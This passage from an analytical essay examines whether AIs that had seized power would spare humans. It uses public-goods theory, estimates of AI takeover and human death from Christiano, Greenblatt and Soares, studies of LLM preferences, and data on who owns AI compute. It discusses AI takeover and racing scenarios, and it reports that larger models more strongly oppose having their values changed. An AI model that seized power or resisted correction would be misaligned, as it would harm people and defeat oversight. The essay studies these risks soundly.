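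However, each dollar given returned only 53 cents to the giver. A selfish player would therefore give nothing, no matter how rich it was, so the group was not privileged in Olson's sense. At most ten of the study's games had unequal endowments, and all of those used a single small model.

Two other designs come close but have similar problems. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents keep their wealth between rounds, so some can become richer than others. But agents that give little also get richer, which makes it hard to tell whether wealth causes stinginess or results from it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) varies how much money a model and its scripted partner receive, but the model always gets back less than it gives. None of these experiments gives a strong agent a reason to contribute alone and then tests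 whether weaker ones stop contributing.

### An experiment that would test who pays

A better test would make the public good something the agents value for its own sake, such as the welfare of villagers who take no part in the game. The instructions would tell each agent how much to value the villagers relative to its own projects. Each agent would first play alone with several endowments. The amount it spent on the villagers would be its isolation purchase, which would show how much concern the instructions had produced.

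The researchers would then put the agents together, with the same resources and concerns as in the earlier example: A would have 900 units and 1% concern, B 50 units and 10%, and C 50 units and 2%. Only A contributes in that example, but all three will contribute if each gives a fixed share instead.

| Change to the game | Total if they follow the model | Total if they give fixed shares |
|---|---|---|
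| None | 9, all from A | 15 |
| B's concern rises to 15% | 9, all from A | 17.5 |
| A's concern falls to 0.1% | 5, all from B | 6.9 |
| A leaves | 5, all from B | 6 |

The first two rows separate the theories most clearly, because B's concern affects the total only if the agents give fixed shares. Small transfers between two contributors would also test the neutrality result.

Each model should take each role in turn, so that differences between companies' models aren't mistaken for effects of wealth. The story and the numbers should be unfamiliar, to make it harder for a model to copy an experiment from its training data. Some agents should get an exact formula for scoring outcomes, and others only a statement that they care a little about the villagers. If only the agents with a formula left the cost to A, free riding might depend on having an explicit score to maximise.

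The most useful version for testing how well B works as a reserve would remove A without warning partway through the game. The researchers could then count how many rounds the villagers went without support before B began to pay.

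## What is known about AI systems' concern and their relative power

Even if someone ran that experiment, it would show only how AIs behave when their instructions tell them how much to care. To predict what real AIs would do for humans, we also need to know how much each one cares, what share of all resources it controls, and what share it would take to keep humans alive. Most available figures are guesses, and guesses about the share needed to keep humans alive span many powers of ten.

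### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano's hope that AIs will be slightly kind to humans rests on how little it would take, perhaps a trillionth of their resources. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also suspects that most minds have messy preferences, so an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. By the same reasoning, an AI could have a tiny preference for humans to be gone, and Christiano accepts that this could also decide the outcome.

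Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, roughly estimated how much AIs would give up by keeping humans alive if they had already taken over against their developers' wishes. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. An AI that expects to use its resources for billions of years loses well under a billionth of them by starting a month late. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of its resources.

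| Greenblatt's estimate, given an AI takeover | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive | 85% |
| A small motivation is not enough | 20% |
| The AIs have a large motivation, above a thousandth | 30% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humans | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| Everyone dies, from any cause | 25% |

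The first two rows imply about a 70% chance that the AIs are slightly kind and that this is enough. Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, partly because the AIs might kill many people while seizing power. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

One reader replied to him that there was at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. Most of that came from the possibility that AIs might keep humans around to trade with aliens later. The reader gave only about 1% to kindness learned in training, because developers who could properly teach an AI to care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a reasonable objection to using today's friendly models as evidence, because an AI that has seized power is probably one whose training went wrong, so it may be less kind than AIs in general.

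Greenblatt's 85% also includes AIs that don't care about humans but expect payment from someone who does, such as aliens. Such an AI would still count as concerned but have less reason to free ride. If the payment goes only to whoever shelters the humans, it is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and an AI that left the job to another would lose the payment.

### Why a race would raise the cost

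Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that are competing in an industrial race and can't coordinate. A small motivation to keep humans alive won't be enough if any AI that acted on it would lose a substantial fraction of its resources to the others. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Elsewhere, he says one way people might be killed is that AIs care about them a bit but fail to coordinate. He points out that going a few days faster gains the AIs very little as a group but can give one of them a much larger share of the total.

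Suppose two equally powerful AIs double their industry every month until nothing is left to claim. If both wait a month for the sake of humans, each still ends up with half of everything, and they lose less than a billionth of what they would have had. If only one waits, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third, so it loses a third of its resources. An AI with a concern of 1% would wait if the other did, but would not wait alone.

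The loss is smaller for an AI that is already far ahead. If an AI holds a share $s$ of all resources and waits while its rivals double theirs, its share falls to $s/(2-s)$, and it loses this fraction of its resources:

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

| Share of all resources | Fraction lost by waiting a month alone |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

An AI with a concern of 1% would therefore wait alone only if it held about 99% of everything. Even then, its restraint might not save anyone. Greenblatt notes that if only some AIs want to expand fast, the expansion will happen anyway unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

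Impatience could have a similar effect even if the AI had no rivals. An AI that discounts the future at 5% a year loses about 0.4% of what it values by waiting a month, which is four million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans. His last exception is an AI that would like humans to survive but never gets around to acting on it. People and organisations rarely act on priorities this small, even when doing so would take few resources.

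Nate Soares, whose post Christiano was answering, doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, competition won't make it harder to spare humans, and their fate will depend on whether the winning AI cares about them. Soares also argues that even a lone AI might find humans inconvenient, because they could build another superintelligence and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each human would still use much less than a trillionth of all resources.

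### Caring about the right thing

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection, which applies even if an AI does spend a little on humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They doubt that the result would be pleasant, because an AI's preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them first.

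The phrase could also mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. The list shows that "caring a little" can go wrong in many ways, but not how likely each is. A builder could misread "a house with a garden" in many ways and still usually get it right. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger point is that a builder and a client, both being human, share most of their assumptions, while an AI may not share ours.

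Soares's disagreement with Christiano is also partly about what counts as survival. In the comments on his post, Soares calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects the AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he counts as killing us.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AIs that each care a little about humans may not share a public good. Suppose one AI, A, keeps a population of humans that it has edited to be more agreeable, while another, B, wants people as they are now. B can't just add to what A provides, so it would have to shelter other humans or stop A from editing these ones. In the second case, the two AIs would be opponents.

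### What current models choose

There is more evidence about the values of today's language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Larger models fitted such scores better, and their choices were more consistent. Fewer than 1% of their sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, in which a model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

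To compare different amounts of a good, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the amount of good $X$, and $a_X$ measures how much the score changes when $N$ grows by a given proportion. Amounts of two different goods are worth the same to the model when their scores are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

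These exchange rates don't measure a model's concern, because they don't show what share of its resources it would spend on humans. In principle, the same curves could be used to work out that share. If a model's values for different goods add up, it will divide its spending among them in proportion to their $a_X$. A model with an $a_X$ of 1 for human welfare and 99 for its own projects would have a concern of 1%, and its preferences would be the Cobb–Douglas ones used earlier. This is hard to do with today's models because they have few projects of their own to ask about.

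An AI's choices between whole outcomes also can't reveal a very small concern for humans. An AI that would spend a millionth of its resources on humans, which could be enough to save everyone, might still choose its own projects over human welfare every time, just as an AI with no concern would.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries by asking each model questions such as which of two people it cares about more. The rankings show which of them a model favours, but not how much it cares about humans compared with anything else.

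Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they would prefer, so the models did not have to give anything up to express a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided long, tedious jobs and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they strongly preferred questions that let them write what they write when left to themselves. But they also preferred questions they could answer very helpfully and questions from people who seemed distressed.

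These choices are about work, so they are weak evidence of how much AIs care about human survival. But they show that models from ten companies have similar tastes. The typical rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for kinds of question and about 0.5 to 0.6 for kinds of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable, and suspected that overlapping training data was the reason. If this extends to concern for humans, AIs will differ mainly in power. The most powerful AI would then also have the largest isolation purchase, and if it did not care about humans, the others would be unlikely to make up for it.

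Tests of how AIs treat animals may give some idea of how they treat beings that can't reward or punish them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested ten leading models as agents choosing between options that were better or worse for animals. Nine chose the better options less often than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7%, about the same as chance, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each scored 19%. The harmful option was always the closest match to the user's request, so the models may just have been doing what they were asked. The result is still worrying because a powerful AI pursuing some other task could overlook humans in the same way.

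### Why the measurements may not carry over

A model's values can depend on what it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The broad order of their preferences hardly changed. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. Rankings within human life and within self-preservation were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

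The way researchers ask can matter even more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five methods to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that affect AIs, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation between models' preferences depended on the method, and 12.4% held across all the methods. If the method had made no difference, the first figure would have exceeded 36.5% only about one time in twenty. Hung estimated that researchers would need about 38 methods to rank a model's preferences reliably. Preferences about human survival might be steadier, but a single method would not be enough to show that.

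Models' measured values also predict their behaviour unevenly. Chiu et al. (2026), in *LitmusValues*, found that the priorities models showed in a set of dilemmas predicted risky behaviour in a separate test. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reports that, in situations unrelated to safety, a similar ranking only sometimes predicted what models did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

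Later systems may differ from these. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in training shows little about what an AI will do once it is smarter and has many more options. Current models have never controlled enough resources to reshape anything, so testing them can't rule this out. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. If that trend continues, developers may have less chance to correct an AI whose concern is too weak, though a kind AI would also be harder to corrupt.

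The measurements' required precision depends on what it takes to save humans. If an AI's concern is a thousand times what is needed, it hardly matters that it might have been 2.47 times higher or lower in another setting. In the earlier example, where humans need 7 units and B gives at most 5, an error of that size in A's concern could change whether humans live.

### Who controls the computing power

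No AI has much power of its own yet, because companies and governments decide what AIs work on. The research group Epoch AI tracks how the specialised chips that AIs run on are divided, and this is the best available guide to how power might be divided later.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google had the most, thanks to the chips it designs itself. Google's share must therefore have been above 14%, the average for the five.

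Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the best-known models, own very little of the computing capacity they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it.

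| | Share of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five largest American owners | 71% |
| OpenAI, as a user | 10–15% |
| Five leading AI developers, as users | Probably under 50% |

Whether an AI's power depends on using chips or owning them could matter a great deal. An AI that OpenAI had lost control of might run on a tenth of the world's chips, but the chips' owners could still cut off the electricity. If the owners' AIs made that decision, the AI running on the most chips might not be the most powerful.

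### One dominant AI or several

These figures fit several large AIs better than one dominant AI, at least at first. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects AI to become less concentrated. In 2026 it described the United States and China as firmly in the lead, but argued that governments increasingly see dependence on foreign AI as a danger and are paying to develop their own. A fall in the value of AI companies could also shift attention from the most advanced systems to cheaper ones, which more countries can build. But Chatham House's forecast is about the AI industry, and a country can have a thriving industry without an AI that could compete with the strongest.

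According to Epoch AI's analysis, the leading developers have been adding computing capacity faster than the rest of the world, and may hold a much larger share within a few years. But once they use most of the world's chips, they can't keep growing faster than factories make new ones. That would make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead just by buying more.

An AI might still get ahead through better software or by taking over its rivals' chips. Soares expects something like this, while Millidge expects diminishing returns to intelligence to hold the leader back. Figures on who owns the chips can't settle the disagreement, because both forecasts are compatible with current ownership. If Soares is right, an AI with 15% of the world's computing capacity could soon have nearly all of it.

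### When copies count as one actor

OpenAI uses its computing capacity to run many copies of several models, not one enormous AI. Whether these copies amount to a single actor can matter as much as their total power. In an earlier example, one AI with 1,000 units and a concern of 1% gave 10 units to humans, while a hundred separate AIs with 10 units each gave only 0.10 units in all.

Copies with the same training do not necessarily act as one. Hung's paper repeats a distinction from research on AI welfare between a model, an instance (one running copy) and a persona (the character it takes on). Results from Trhlik and colleagues suggest that a copy writing a school essay and one writing a video script could value human lives differently. In the fishing game, copies of most models ruined the shared lake even though they played only with one another.

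Copies are more likely to act as one if they all want the same outcomes and don't care which copy brings them about. Suppose a hundred copies want more factories and also care a little about humans. If each is equally happy with a factory built by any of the others, no copy gains by keeping its own resources and leaving the others to help humans. They all agree on how best to divide their combined resources, and humans get 10 units. But if each copy mainly wants itself to keep running, the copies compete despite their identical characters, and humans may get as little as 0.10 units.

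Even selfish copies might cooperate if each expected the others to reason exactly as it does. A copy with 10 units might then treat its decision as a decision for all hundred. It would choose $g$, the amount that each of them gives, to maximise

$$0.01 \ln(100g) + 0.99 \ln(10 - g)$$

The best choice is 0.1 units each, so humans again get 10 units in all. The reasoning is weaker for copies with different memories and tasks, since they can't be sure the others will reach the same conclusion. But a prompt to think in roughly this way helped the agents in the fishing game.

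Different models can also act as a single agent if they share a budget. An owner or a governing AI that collected 1% of every model's resources for humans would give them the same 10 units, regardless of each model's preferences.

Copies of an AI that act as one give humans more while they care about humans, but they also lose that concern all at once. An update that removes it from the model removes it from every copy that receives the update. An estimate of the chance that at least one AI cares about humans should therefore usually count a million copies as one AI.

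### Which AIs could pay alone

We can now combine concern, power and cost. An AI with a concern of $c$ and a share $s$ of all resources spends $cs$ of the total on humans if it acts alone. Let $k$ be the share of all resources needed to keep humans alive. The AI can save them by itself if

$$cs > k$$

The table shows the concern this requires at several costs. The middle column uses the upper estimate of OpenAI's share of computing capacity.

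| Share of all resources needed | AI with 1% of resources | AI with 15% | AI with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 900 million |
| A millionth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| A thousandth | 1 in 10 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 900 |
| A hundredth | Everything it has | 1 in 15 | 1 in 90 |

If Greenblatt is right that saving humans takes less than a billionth of all resources, an AI that held 1% of resources and spent a millionth of its share on humans would spend at least ten times what they need. If a thousand AIs split all resources equally, any one of them with that much concern could save humans alone. Many AIs could then save humans, so it would matter little whether the most powerful one was among them.

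If saving humans takes a thousandth of all resources, an AI with 1% of them needs a concern of 10% to do it alone, while one with 90% needs only about 0.11%. An AI with a concern of 0.1%, the lower limit of what Greenblatt calls a large motivation, could save humans alone only if it controlled everything. With a concern of 1% it would need a tenth of all resources, and with 0.2% it would need half. At most one AI can have more than half, so if all the AIs have a concern of about 0.2%, only the largest could save humans alone. The others couldn't easily make up the difference together, because each would leave part of it to the rest, unless each knew that humans would die without its contribution.

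Waiting for the sake of humans requires more concern in a race between AIs that double their industry every month than in almost any other case in the table. By the same rule, an AI with 1% of all resources would wait only if its concern was above 50%. With 15% of resources it would need 46%, and with 90% it would need 9%. If all the AIs agreed to wait, a concern of one billionth might again be enough.

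Opposition from another AI could also increase the resources needed to protect humans. If destroying protection takes as many resources as building it, an opponent with a tenth of all resources could force the others to spend up to a tenth of all resources on protection. An AI that held the remaining 90% would then need a concern of more than 11% to save humans by itself.
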